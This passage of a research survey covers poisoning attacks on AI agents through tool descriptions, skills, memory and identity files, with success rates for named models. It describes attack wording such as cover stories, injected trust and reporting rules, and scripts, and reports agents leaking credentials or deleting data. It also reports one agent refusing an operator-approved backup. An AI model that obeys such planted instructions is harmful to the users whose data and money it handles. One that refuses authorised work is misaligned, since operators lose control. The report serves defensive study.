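The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, which supports this conclusion. The results for size are less clear. With reasoning on, the rates were 41.8% for the 8B model, 27.1% for 14B, 58.5% for 32B and 50.6% for 235B.

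How a description ties the malicious action to a later task matters more than how forcefully it is worded. When the researchers took commands that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and put them in descriptions instead, almost none worked. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the MCPTox attacks. A tool result arrives in the middle of a task, but a description is there from the start, so it needs to indicate when its instruction applies. Marking the text as important added only 2.0 percentage points to the average success rate, and an order to ignore previous instructions added 2.6. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the importance marker cut the success rate of attacks that change arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%. A filter that removed only emphatic phrases would therefore leave most of these attacks working.

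Attack success rates also depend heavily on the choice of test cases. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) ran 32 poisoning cases five times each through a real coding client, Cline. In three of the benchmark's risk categories (command execution, code injection and leaks of sensitive information), attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 81% to 96% of the time, compared with 34.3% in MCPTox. The rates were 98% to 100% for GPT-4o and 82% to 98% for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-4o also completed the user's own request in at least 99% of runs, so users would seldom have had a failed task to alert them.

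### Automating implicit tool poisoning

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) uses the term "implicit tool poisoning" for attacks in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. MCPTox had used handwritten templates for these attacks. In *MCP-ITP*, a language model revises the poisoned tool's description over several rounds, based on which tools a test model calls after reading it. The researchers compared the revised descriptions with the handwritten ones on MCPTox's 548 cases of added steps.

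Automation raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82.9% on o1-mini and from 44.8% to 78.4% on DeepSeek-V3. It made little difference on DeepSeek-R1 (66.0% to 66.7%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.0% to 47.6%). Each figure comes from a single evaluation.

The paper's highest figure, 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, should be treated with some caution. Li and colleagues report a 48.2% success rate for the handwritten attacks on this model, whereas MCPTox reported between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same attack type, depending on the wording. The two papers broadly agree on the other models they share, so the o1-mini result is probably a better guide to the upper end. None of the models in the comparison dates from 2026.

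### Newer models and longer tasks

Some models released in 2026 resist these attacks much better. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in 12 configurations for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, a paper for a November workshop. Eleven configurations used a framework (a software library for building agents), and one used OpenAI's interface directly. Each agent had access to a legitimate server and a malicious one. The researchers let the agents execute their tool calls and set up a server to record whether secrets arrived.

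Across 45 attack scenarios, 22.9% of trials were vulnerable. The researchers confirmed that a secret had leaked in 12.1% of those, or about 2.8% of all trials. In the other vulnerable trials, the agent had made the attacker's call or contacted the attacker's server without a confirmed leak. The overall rate includes 26 scenarios that put the malicious text in tool descriptions and others that put it in places such as parameter descriptions and tool results.

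The rates by model ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 trials (1.5%). It explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 trials (about 42%), whereas the highest refusal rate in MCPTox was under 3%. More capable models are therefore not necessarily more vulnerable. However, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and still sent the data, so recognising an attack does not always prevent it.

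These low rates are for scenarios based largely on published techniques. Developers may have trained their models against similar examples, and an attacker who adapted the text to a particular model might succeed more often.

The choice of framework made little difference. Shaikh and Montaruli found no intentional defence against tool poisoning in any framework, and nine had attack success rates between 23% and 26%. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI (16.6%) because it rejects a tool whose name is already in use, and for AG2 (4.6%) because of restrictions in the component that executes its calls.

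*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found a smaller improvement between model generations, although it measured how often agents called the malicious tool itself. In the five test conditions that relied on the wording of descriptions, the older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) called it about 39% of the time on average, and the newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) 30%. Claude Opus 4.6 never called it in three of the five conditions but did so half the time in another.

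Most of these tests involve short tasks, and a poisoned description may have less influence over a long one. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a 20-round task and a malicious tool whose description told them to call it whenever a certain piece of garbled text appeared. The text appeared at a different round in each test. Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes called the tool in the early rounds, but its rate soon fell to nearly zero. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7B did not respond to the text even in the early rounds. These are older models, and the experiment did not test changed arguments. A more elaborate attack in the same paper lasted longer, so a long task does not reliably protect an agent.

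### Limits on description length

A client could cap the length of tool descriptions, which would leave an attacker less room for instructions. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites two existing thresholds. OpenAI rejects descriptions longer than 1,024 characters (about 250 tokens), and Chrome's security guidance recommends warning users above 500 characters (about 125 tokens).

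The paper examines attacks that change the arguments in calls to the poisoned tool itself. The attacker publishes a copy of a useful tool, gets the agent to choose it, and uses its description to replace a value in the call. In the invoice example, the poisoned tool would be a copied payment tool that the firm uses, instead of a converter it doesn't use. The poisoned descriptions average 70 tokens, well below both thresholds.

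The attacks were effective on recent models. The researchers used tasks from three benchmarks and counted an attack as successful only if it also evaded five detectors. The success rates for GPT-5.6-Luna were 100% on MCP Security Bench (16 tasks), 77.8% on MCP-SafetyBench (18 tasks) and 62.7% on MCPTox (75 tasks). For Qwen3.8-27B, they were 93.8%, 100% and 72.0%, respectively. The researchers attribute the lower rates on MCPTox to users having stated the value that the attacker wanted to replace. The lower rates are also partly due to the detectors, since Qwen3.8-27B's rate on MCPTox was 88.0% before they removed any descriptions. An agent can therefore often enter the wrong value even when the user has specified the right one.

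Dai and colleagues also tested a length limit on an earlier attack, which normally produces descriptions of several hundred tokens. They report that the limit reduced its success rate on MCP Security Bench from 81.2% to 31%, but the first figure appears to be the rate before any detection and the second the rate after it, both for Qwen3.8-27B. With detectors in both cases, the attack's successes on that model fell from 11 in 16 tasks to 5. On GPT-5.6-Luna, they rose from 11 to 14. The average success rate across eight models fell from 72.7% to 45.5%.

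That test used a limit of about 70 tokens, much stricter than either existing threshold. Several other attacks in the comparison would typically fit under those thresholds. Handwritten attacks that marked the malicious text as important averaged 94 tokens, and attacks produced by the MCP-ITP method averaged 106. On the MCPTox tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, they succeeded 77.4% and 85.3% of the time, respectively, before detection.

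A length limit low enough to exclude all of these would also affect legitimate tools. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for fifty tools is 200 to 400 tokens per definition, including the parameters. An attacker may also need only one sentence to redirect a payment. A limit can weaken the longest attacks on some models, but it can't be the main defence against poisoned descriptions.

Short descriptions give a reviewer less to read. Microsoft recommends that organisations review changes to production tool descriptions as rigorously as changes to a system prompt, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions such as accessing financial data.

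## Influencing how the agent interprets retrieved information

An attacker can use an extension to change what the agent concludes from the data it retrieves, without altering the data or the tools. A log of the agent's tool calls may not reveal this, though it can reveal an unexpected tool, an extra call or a wrong account number.

Suppose the clerk's agent finds an email in which a cleaning company announces a new bank account. The mail tool returns the message exactly as it arrived, and the firm's supplier list still has the old account number. The agent must decide whether the email is a routine update, a mistake or an attempted fraud. Let q be the clerk's request, D everything the agent has retrieved, and e the text of its extensions. The agent's conclusion y is then a draw from the model's distribution:

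y ~ M(q, D, e)

The same retrieved data can lead an agent to different conclusions under different instructions, so an attacker who writes some of those instructions doesn't need to change the data. The instructions can set rules for which sources to trust and what to report, or direct the agent to treat data as commands. A tool can also return instructions for interpreting its results along with the results themselves.

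### Rules about which sources to trust

An invoice skill may need to rank sources because invoices, emails and supplier records often disagree, and an agent without guidance might stop at every difference in a postal address. Suppose the skill's author adds a rule that a supplier's latest message is the authoritative record of its details. This works well for phone numbers. But under the same rule, the agent would treat the new account number in the cleaning company's email as correct, and the conflict with the supplier list as a sign that the list needs updating.

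A rule can also make the agent ignore a source. Many mail systems label messages from unfamiliar senders, and the agent might see such a label on the cleaning company's email. If the skill described these labels as false alarms, the warning would still be in the context window but might no longer affect the agent's decision.

The firm requires a person to approve payments to new accounts, but the agent can pay the wrong account without recognizing that this rule applies. If it concludes that the email corrects an old error in the supplier list, it may not classify the account as new, and then it won't apply the rule.

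Businesses already try to plant source-trust rules in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) described this practice on 10 February and called it "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened the reader's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt asked for a summary, but it also asked the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and free software for adding the buttons was available.

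These prompts arrived through links rather than extensions. Microsoft counted the attempts, not how many answers changed, and reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Someone writing an extension has an easier task in one respect, because the agent already reads the extension for guidance.

Trust in a source can also extend further than the user would expect. Microsoft points out that many of the websites had comment sections, and an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may give extra weight to whatever strangers post there. A skill might also contain a rule to trust all invoices from a certain billing platform, which would include invoices from anyone who opened an account there.

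### Rules about what to report

After paying, the agent reports to the clerk. The skill's author could add a rule telling the agent to keep this report short and leave out discrepancies it has already resolved. The agent would then accurately report that it paid 14 invoices and give the total, but the clerk would never learn that one supplier's account number had changed.

A clerk who checked each sentence of this report would find no error. To notice the omission, they would have to compare the report with the original emails, which is the work they gave the agent. The rule doesn't look suspicious either, since a firm might write the same one to keep reports short.

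An instruction to trust a particular source can also make an assistant omit information. In one of Microsoft's hypothetical scenarios, a parent asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old. The assistant has an instruction to treat the game's publisher as authoritative, and its answer leaves out the unmoderated chat and the aggressive in-game purchases.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, describes a much blunter rule about reporting in a ClawHub skill that claims to build mobile apps. The skill's SKILL.md opens with a mandatory policy that limits the agent to one fixed reply, forbids explanations and status updates, and requires it to act only through command execution. A user would notice that the agent had stopped explaining itself, but a rule that removed one kind of detail from an otherwise normal report would be harder to spot.

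### Rules that turn data into commands

Saha and colleagues give the example of an email skill with an added instruction to execute messages from a particular sender as higher-priority commands. Any message from that sender can then direct the agent.

In the invoice example, the skill's author might describe a certain address as belonging to a payments coordinator whose messages the agent must carry out first. The attack would then take place in stages:

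1. The firm installs the skill, which contains no instruction to pay or disclose anything improper.
2. The author later sends an email from the coordinator's address.
3. The agent finds the email while searching for invoices and, because of the skill, reads it as an instruction.
4. It carries out the request with the mail and payment tools it already has.

The author can wait until the firm has installed the skill to decide what to ask for, and can send different instructions to different victims. Someone who reviewed the skill would find the rule about the sender but not the later commands.

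The rule may also help other attackers, because anyone can read a skill in a public registry and learn which sender the agent obeys. If the firm's mail system accepts forged sender addresses, those attackers could send the agent commands too.

Saha and colleagues created 94 malicious variants of skills to test whether a registry's scanners would block them. They did not test whether agents would obey the instructions, so their results give no success rate for this kind of attack.

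A skill can also get new instructions from a server after it is installed. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (VirusTotal, February 2026) describes a ClawHub skill called wake-up that installs a file named HEARTBEAT.md and directs the agent to process it every four hours. The agent contacts an outside server each time and can receive new instructions. VirusTotal thinks the current skill may be an art project or a social experiment, but the same method would let an attacker change an agent's instructions without publishing a new version of the skill.

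### Results with their own reading instructions

Tool results often need explanation. A financial service may label its figures as provisional, and an error message may include a suggested next step. An agent that ignored all such notes would make more mistakes.

Suppose the firm adds a tool that looks up suppliers in a company register. For the cleaning company, the tool returns the correct registration number and address, along with a note that the company recently changed owners and that new bank details are normal after a sale. The note gives the agent an innocent explanation for the suspicious email just as the agent is deciding what the email means, but it contains no instructions.

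Unlike the text of a skill, this note need not exist until the agent calls the tool. The server can generate it in response to a particular query and return only the plain data to a reviewer. The tool's description can be accurate, so comparing it with the approved version would not reveal the note.

*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes DrunkAgent, a related attack on recommendation systems whose agents read product descriptions. The attacker adds instructions and a promotional phrase to an item's description. The instructions make the agent responsible for that item keep the phrase in its memory, and the phrase then promotes the item in later recommendations. Here the attacker controls the data rather than the tool that returns it, but both attacks combine information with instructions for handling it.

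### Persistence through identity files and memory

At the start of every session, some agents load files that define their identity or general behaviour. In OpenClaw, these include AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, which holds rules about the assistant's personality and identity. Text that a skill writes into either file takes effect even when the skill doesn't load.

VirusTotal found this in a skill called devinism, which is billed as an AI religion and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread. Its installation instructions include downloading and running a script, which adds "reminders" to both files. Deleting the skill's folder may leave these lines in place. VirusTotal calls this a "cognitive rootkit", after rootkits, malware that hides deep in an operating system. The script leaves text behind, so no suspicious process has to keep running.

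VirusTotal suggests that an attacker could use the same method to make an agent quietly prefer certain websites or run commands without asking. If the invoice skill wrote its rule about suppliers' latest messages into the firm's instruction file, the rule would still apply after the firm replaced the skill with a safer one.

A more extreme change is to redefine the agent's purpose. Guo and colleagues found two skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist, that describe the agent as an autonomous sovereign being. A helper script then replaces the purpose stated in the agent's prompt with serving a particular person and project. It also adds the goals of collecting other agents' system prompts and spreading the project to those agents. An agent with this purpose would read another agent's message as information to collect or a chance to recruit that agent, even if the user had asked only for a summary.

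OpenClaw also lets skills insert guidance files at start-up through a mechanism called a hook. *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identified 134 popular ClawHub skills that used hooks of this general kind. The highest-rated of these, which had 221,000 downloads, adjusts the agent's behaviour based on how people use it. Many skills therefore shape the agent's behaviour from the start of a session as part of their normal function, and a registry could not ban this without breaking them.

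Liu and colleagues used the start-up hook to insert guidance that describes harmful actions as routine practice. In one example, the guidance presents a project's version-control records as disposable files. The agent sees the same files as before but now classifies the records as disposable, so when the user later asks it to free some disk space, it deletes them, erasing the project's entire history.

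The researchers built 26 malicious skills and tested them on six models. The paper's abstract reports success rates of 16.0% to 64.2% over 52 user prompts, while its introduction reports 78 prompts and rates of up to 89%. The lower range is safer to cite until the researchers explain the difference. Both sets of figures cover harmful actions such as deleting files and stealing credentials, so they exclude cases where the agent's interpretation changed but no such action followed.

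Many assistants also have a memory that stores facts and preferences between conversations. *MEMORY Wins All* distinguishes the false or biased content that enters a memory from the instruction that makes the agent keep it, and the two can arrive by different paths. For example, the invoice skill could contain a harmless-looking instruction to remember suppliers' payment details, and a fraudulent email could supply those details, without either text mentioning the other.

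Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested how easily an outside document, web page or code repository can make an assistant store a false memory about its user. The highest storage rates were 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi-K2.6. But a stored memory has no effect until the assistant retrieves it and uses it. The chance that it affects a given later session is

P(effect) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved)

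Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant stores a false memory 99.8% of the time, retrieves it in 10% of later sessions and uses it in half of those. The chance of an effect in any one session is then about 5%. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one effect over 20 sessions is about 64%. A test that ended after one or two sessions would probably miss the effect.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) tracks poisoned data through these later stages in agents that create many other memories before and after the attack. A single poisoned observation could influence behaviour in later sessions, but the memory systems differed substantially in how often they retrieved it, how far it spread and how much it changed the agent's actions. A high storage rate on one assistant is therefore a poor predictor of the attack's effect on another.

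### Measuring a slanted answer

Researchers have measured this effect less well than attacks on tool choice and tool calls, mainly because a slanted summary involves no single forbidden action that a test can count. If an agent sends a private key to a stranger's server, a tester can confirm the attack from one log entry. But if the agent describes a supplier's email as routine, the skill may have caused that, or the agent may have reached the same conclusion without it.

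The SKILL-INJECT benchmark's breakdown by category lists 76 injections, 19 of which aim to bias or manipulate the agent's output. Only data theft has more, with 26. Schmotz and colleagues don't report success rates by category, so readers can't tell from the overall results how often the biasing injections worked.

Their scoring method is also less suited to attacks on how an agent interprets information than to other attacks. A language model judged each run from the agent's final output, the files in its working folder and a record of its shell commands. It counted an attack as successful if commands, file changes or network requests showed that the agent had carried out the injected instruction. An agent that writes a one-sided report may run the same commands and create the same file as an agent that writes a fair one.

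Guo and colleagues used a language model to generate 228 skills intended to put biased or false content into an agent's answers, then ran each skill in a coding agent. Of these, 158 (69.3%) passed verification, compared with 94.5% of skills that carried malicious code. The 69.3% is not an attack success rate, because the researchers also passed skills whose injected instruction the agent had recognised and refused, and the generator could revise a failed skill and try again. Text-only attacks left no trace in the system logs, so the verdict depended on keywords in the agent's answer or on a language model's judgement. Only one of the 703 malicious skills the researchers collected from public sources manipulated content in this way.

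A better test would compare many answers to the same request, with and without the suspect text. For the invoice skill, researchers could give the agent mailboxes that each contain one changed account number, and count how many reports mention the change. The effect of the added text e′ is the difference

Δ = P(mentioned | q, D, e) − P(mentioned | q, D, e + e′)

The runs without the added text are essential because agents sometimes leave out important facts on their own. Wang's experiment on praise in tool listings used a similar paired comparison, but its outcome was easier to record because the model either picked the praised tool or did not.

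Detecting a small effect would require many runs. Suppose the agent mentions the change in 90 of 100 reports without the added rule and in 85 of 100 with it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 4.7 percentage points, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance. At the same rates, the gap would reach two standard errors only with about 350 runs of each kind. The researchers would also need to decide in advance which facts a fair report must contain, which is harder for a news summary or a product recommendation than for a changed account number.

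A firm using the skill cannot easily make this comparison, because its records contain one report for each batch of invoices and don't show what the agent would have written without the skill.

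## Influencing whether the agent judges an action safe

Even if the clerk's agent has the right tool, a filled-in call and permission to make payments, it can still decide whether to pay the cleaning company, ask the clerk or refuse. An attacker who can influence this decision only has to get the agent to regard the payment as permitted, and does not need to hide it from the agent.

### What the agent has to go on

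The user's request shows what the user wants but leaves out most of the steps. The clerk asked the agent to pay last week's invoices and didn't mention archiving confirmations or updating supplier records. An agent that refused every step its user hadn't mentioned would finish very few tasks.

The operator's policy fills some of the gaps. For example, the firm's instruction file requires a person to approve payments to new accounts. But nobody can write a rule for every step, and a general rule such as "send files only to approved destinations" helps only if the agent knows which destinations the firm has approved.

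For everything else, the agent relies on the extension's account of what is normal. People install an invoice skill partly because it explains how firms usually handle invoices. If the skill contains a statement that the firm archives every confirmation on a certain server, the agent usually cannot check whether this is true.

Bayes' rule shows how much weight such a statement deserves. Let A mean that the firm has authorised a step, and let s be a statement in the skill to that effect. In terms of odds,

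P(A | s) / P(not A | s) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(s | A) / P(s | not A)]

The last factor is the ratio of how often the statement accompanies authorised steps to how often it accompanies unauthorised ones. An attacker can write the statement as easily as an honest author can, so the ratio may be close to 1, in which case the statement should not affect the agent's judgement. If 20% of legitimate skills with a backup step describe the step as approved, and 80% of malicious ones do, the ratio is 0.25 and the reassurance ought to make the agent more suspicious. Models do not perform this calculation, and most of the models researchers have tested often accept the reassurance without question.

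An attacker can make a harmful action look routine or make its destination look trusted. Wang, Tu and colleagues demonstrated both in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), using a live copy of OpenClaw with access to Gmail, local files and a Stripe payment account in test mode. The unmodified agent asked for confirmation before issuing a batch of refunds. After the researchers had it save a false memory that such refunds were routine, it responded to a request for the usual refunds by issuing them without asking for confirmation.

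In the other case, they had the agent record an outside address as its owner's backup location. When they asked it to copy its configuration there, it uploaded the owner's credentials. According to the researchers, the agent still recognised the credentials as sensitive but treated the destination as authorised. Training a model to recognise sensitive data would therefore not have prevented the upload.

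### The backup example

SKILL-INJECT, the February 2026 benchmark, includes a version of the backup attack on a presentation skill that works in both of these ways. In the skill's list of design principles, below advice on branding and colours, Schmotz and colleagues added an instruction to back up the presentation to "our central server" after every change. The word "backup" gives the transfer an ordinary purpose, and "our" implies that the server belongs to the user's organisation. Without a policy on backups, nothing in the context window confirms or contradicts this, so the agent may send the file to the attacker's server as part of the edit.

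If the item had told the agent to give the file to a stranger, the network request would have been the same. The wording changes only how the agent classifies the request.

Some of the benchmark's other injections use similar cover stories for much worse actions. In one, a supposed database integrity check ends with the agent deleting the databases. In another, the agent encrypts the user's documents, supposedly to protect the data, but the password goes to the attacker and the agent deletes the originals.

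### One injection under three policies

SKILL-INJECT has 23 skills and 202 injection-task pairs, each combining an inserted instruction with a user's request. In 76 pairs the instruction is plainly harmful, such as an order to delete the user's files, and an agent should never follow it. The other 126 use contextual injections, such as an instruction to make a backup, whose harm depends on the setting.

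Schmotz and colleagues ran each contextual injection under three conditions. With no policy, the agent had only its default configuration. A permitting policy authorised the action, so the agent ought to carry it out. A forbidding policy marked the action as a violation, so carrying it out was a clear security failure. They consider the no-policy condition ambiguous. They think an agent should be cautious there, but that penalising it heavily for acting would reward agents for refusing too much.

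The table shows how often each agent carried out the inserted instruction. The last column covers the plainly harmful injections, for which the paper reports results for eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, permitted | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
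| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% | 42.7% |

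The paper's text gives higher figures for contextual injections with no policy than its full results table does. The text's figures range from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, while the table gives 8.6% and 67.6% for those models. This report uses the table, which is probably right because two three-model averages elsewhere in the paper (26.1% with a forbidding policy and 43.1% with a permitting one) match it exactly. The percentages also correspond to 139 contextual pairs and 82 plainly harmful ones, slightly more than the benchmark's stated totals.

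A good agent would score near 0% when the policy forbids the action and near 100% when the policy permits it. The gap between the two columns therefore measures how well an agent uses the policy:

D = P(carries out | permitted) − P(carries out | forbidden)

D averages 18 points across the eleven models and is highest, at 29.5, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which still carried out 45.3% of the forbidden actions. It is only 9.3 points for Haiku 4.5 and 6.4 for Sonnet 4.5. Haiku looks the safest in the table, possibly in part because it does less of what a skill contains. It rarely carried out an inserted instruction under any policy, and with no policy it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5.

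The design may understate how well the models can use a policy. The permitting text for the backup names the attacker's server as an approved destination, while the forbidding text only prohibits transfers to unapproved destinations or without proper logging, so an agent given the forbidding text must work out that this server is unapproved. Both texts open by saying that the actions described below may seem ambiguous but are necessary, which is an odd way to introduce a prohibition.

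The researchers also had to put the policy in the system prompt for Claude Code and Gemini CLI but in AGENTS.md for Codex. Differences between vendors may therefore partly reflect the policy's placement.

*SkillAttack* (2026), by another team, reports much lower success rates for the benchmark's injections, which it uses as a comparison for its own attack. Plainly harmful injections succeeded at most 43% of the time, and contextual ones about 20% of the time or less. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 17% and 20%, compared with 46.3% and 32.4% in the original experiment. The absolute figures thus depend heavily on the set-up, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable.

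### Plainly harmful instructions

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out plainly harmful instructions more often than ambiguous ones. One possible explanation is that several of the harmful injections tell the agent to run a bundled script with an innocent name. An agent that reads only SKILL.md sees what looks like a file check or a backup, and would have to open the script to see the harm.

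These rates come from single attempts. Schmotz and colleagues also placed 36 of the plainly harmful injections at five different positions in the skill file and counted those that worked at least once. That share was 66.7% for Sonnet 4.5, 61.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 8.3% for Haiku 4.5. Changing the user's request instead of the injection's position made no statistically significant difference.

If each attempt on Sonnet had a 46.3% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, much more often than the observed 66.7%. The two tests used different sets of injections and different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Sonnet reliably refuses some instructions and reliably carries out others.

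### Adding to the description or using a script

Schmotz and colleagues also tested whether it helps an attacker to add a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent sees first, as well as to the body. On average across three models, the sentence raised the rate for forbidden actions from 26.1% to 43.7%. The rate rose from 46.8% to 64.5% with no policy, and from 43.1% to 50.1% with a permitting policy.

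These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text reports smaller gains, such as 16.8 points instead of 17.6 for forbidden actions, and describes the effect as strongest for those actions. In the table, the gain is almost the same with no policy (17.7 points). But the forbidding policy had lowered the rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, and the extra sentence reversed most of that reduction. The researchers suggest that the description makes the action seem an expected part of the skill before the agent considers the warning.

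Moving the action into a script also made attacks more likely to succeed. Contextual injections succeeded 71.8% of the time when the skill told the agent to run a bundled script, and 53.8% when the skill's text described the action. For plainly harmful injections, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The paper's text reports an average gain of more than 30 points, but the gains in its table are 18 and 9 points. The researchers found that the models often ran the script without checking it.

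An attack that uses a script of this kind relies on code as well as text. The text gives the agent a reason to run the script and describes the result as routine.

Rewording an instruction can also lead an agent to accept an action it would otherwise refuse. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) reworded SKILL-INJECT's instructions in four ways, for instance by presenting them as part of the skill's configuration or translating the skill into Spanish or Japanese. On 43 injection-task pairs, the original wording succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 55.8% of cases, and at least one wording succeeded in 81.4%. The researchers had selected these pairs because the new wordings worked well on them, so the figures do not apply to the whole benchmark.

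### What warnings achieve

In SKILL-INJECT, policies forbidding the actions made some models much less likely to carry them out. The rate fell from 30.2% to 6.5% for GPT-5.2, from 26.6% to 7.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 59.7% to 25.9% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The Gemini models changed less, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose slightly.

An operator would not normally know which action to forbid, so Fujinuma and colleagues tested a general security policy on 139 pairs. Its 48 rules covered all the benchmark's attack categories. The policy reduced the rate on Sonnet 4.5 from 36.0% to 26.6%, while a warning that named the exact action reduced it to 23.0%. Task completion rose slightly, from 80% to 81% with the policy and 83% with the warning.

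The exact warning may be no better than the general policy. The observed difference is 3.6 points, and its standard error is about 5 points with 139 runs of each. More detailed warnings may therefore bring little further improvement on this model, which still carried out almost a quarter of the actions after the researchers told it exactly what to avoid.

Agents can also refuse steps that their operator has authorised. Opus 4.5 carried out 26.6% of contextual injections when given no policy, but only 1.4% when the policy permitted them. In one case it set up a version-control repository as asked but refused to run the approved backup script. It described the policy permitting the script as malicious text inserted to look authoritative. Schmotz and colleagues suspect that trying to reassure the model made it more wary.

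Given the Bayesian argument above, this suspicion is reasonable when the reassurance might come from the attacker. Here it came from the operator, through the system prompt, but the agent could not reliably tell the difference. The researchers tried several other headings for the policy, without much improvement. A firm whose agent behaved like this could not use a written policy to approve an unusual but legitimate backup. Several language models had the same problem when the researchers tested them as judges of skills.

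### Newer models

Tests done since the SKILL-INJECT paper appeared in February 2026 show that newer models differ widely. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent combinations of model and harness with 687 single-session attacks, which put a harmful step into a skill's instructions, reference documents or scripts. To decide whether an attack had worked, the researchers checked the state of the machine afterwards, for instance whether a protected file had become readable, instead of asking a language model.

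The table covers the six combinations for which the paper breaks down its results. "Plain text" means a harmful instruction written into one of the skill's existing documents, and "refused" means the agent noticed the suspicious content and explicitly declined to follow it.

| Model | All attacks | Plain text | Scripts | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 19.2% | 69.6% | 37.8% |
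| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 43.0% | 88.0% | 25.3% |
| Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 62.3% | 66.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 63.6% | 78.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 80.1% | 71.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 89.4% | 70.7% | 2.8% |

The paper describes scripts as substantially more effective than documents, which is true of four of these models. But on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, plain text worked better than harmful code in the skill's own scripts. On both models, a document that pointed the agent to a newly added script worked best, succeeding 94.0% of the time.

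Some attacks failed because the agent never used the altered file. In Claude Code, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded in 27.4% of all runs, but in 41.3% of runs where the agent used the file. In OpenCode, another harness, the rates were 35.1% and 40.5%. The success rate once the agent used the file was therefore about the same in both harnesses, and Claude Code seems to have protected the model mainly because the agent used the file less often there.

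Ning and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the system prompt that skills might contain malicious content, which the agents should disregard. The agents still had to work out which content was malicious, and nearly all of them carried out more than 70% of the attacks. The researchers tested only the attacks that had worked best without a warning, so the results may not apply to the average attack, but they do show that a general warning is not enough against a well-disguised one.

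Opus 4.7's caution reduced the share of users' tasks it completed from 61.4% with the original skills to 47.6% with the altered ones. None of the other five models lost more than about 6 points. The researchers point out that an agent that rejects suspicious content may also stop using the parts of the skill it needs.

Wang and colleagues found lower success rates for text instructions than for scripts in their OpenClaw tests. Instructions in SKILL.md led to the harmful action in 3.3% of runs on Claude Opus 4.6, 35% on GPT-5.4, 40% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75% on the older Sonnet 4.5. Harmful scripts succeeded in 100% of runs on Opus 4.6 and 77.1% on GPT-5.4. The text tests used only 12 scenarios, each run five times per model, and involved conspicuous actions such as emailing a passport scan or cancelling subscriptions.

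False memories worked much better than skill text. With a false memory already in place, Opus 4.6 took the harmful action in 80% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 85%. The comparison is not quite fair, since the user's request in these runs could refer directly to the false habit, as in the refund case. Even so, a model that nearly always rejects a harmful instruction in a skill may take the same action when its memory lists that action as one of its owner's habits.

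These results suggest that some newer models resist malicious instructions in skills much better than others, but that none resists them reliably. Tests of tool descriptions do not show how well a model resists such instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in only 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning trials, but an odd sentence about another company's tool is easier to recognise than a harmful step in a procedure. Anthropic lists prompt-injection robustness among the safety evaluations in its system card for Claude Opus 5, but a good score on instructions planted in emails or web pages would not show that the model resists malicious skills either.

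### Labels that let a client skip approval

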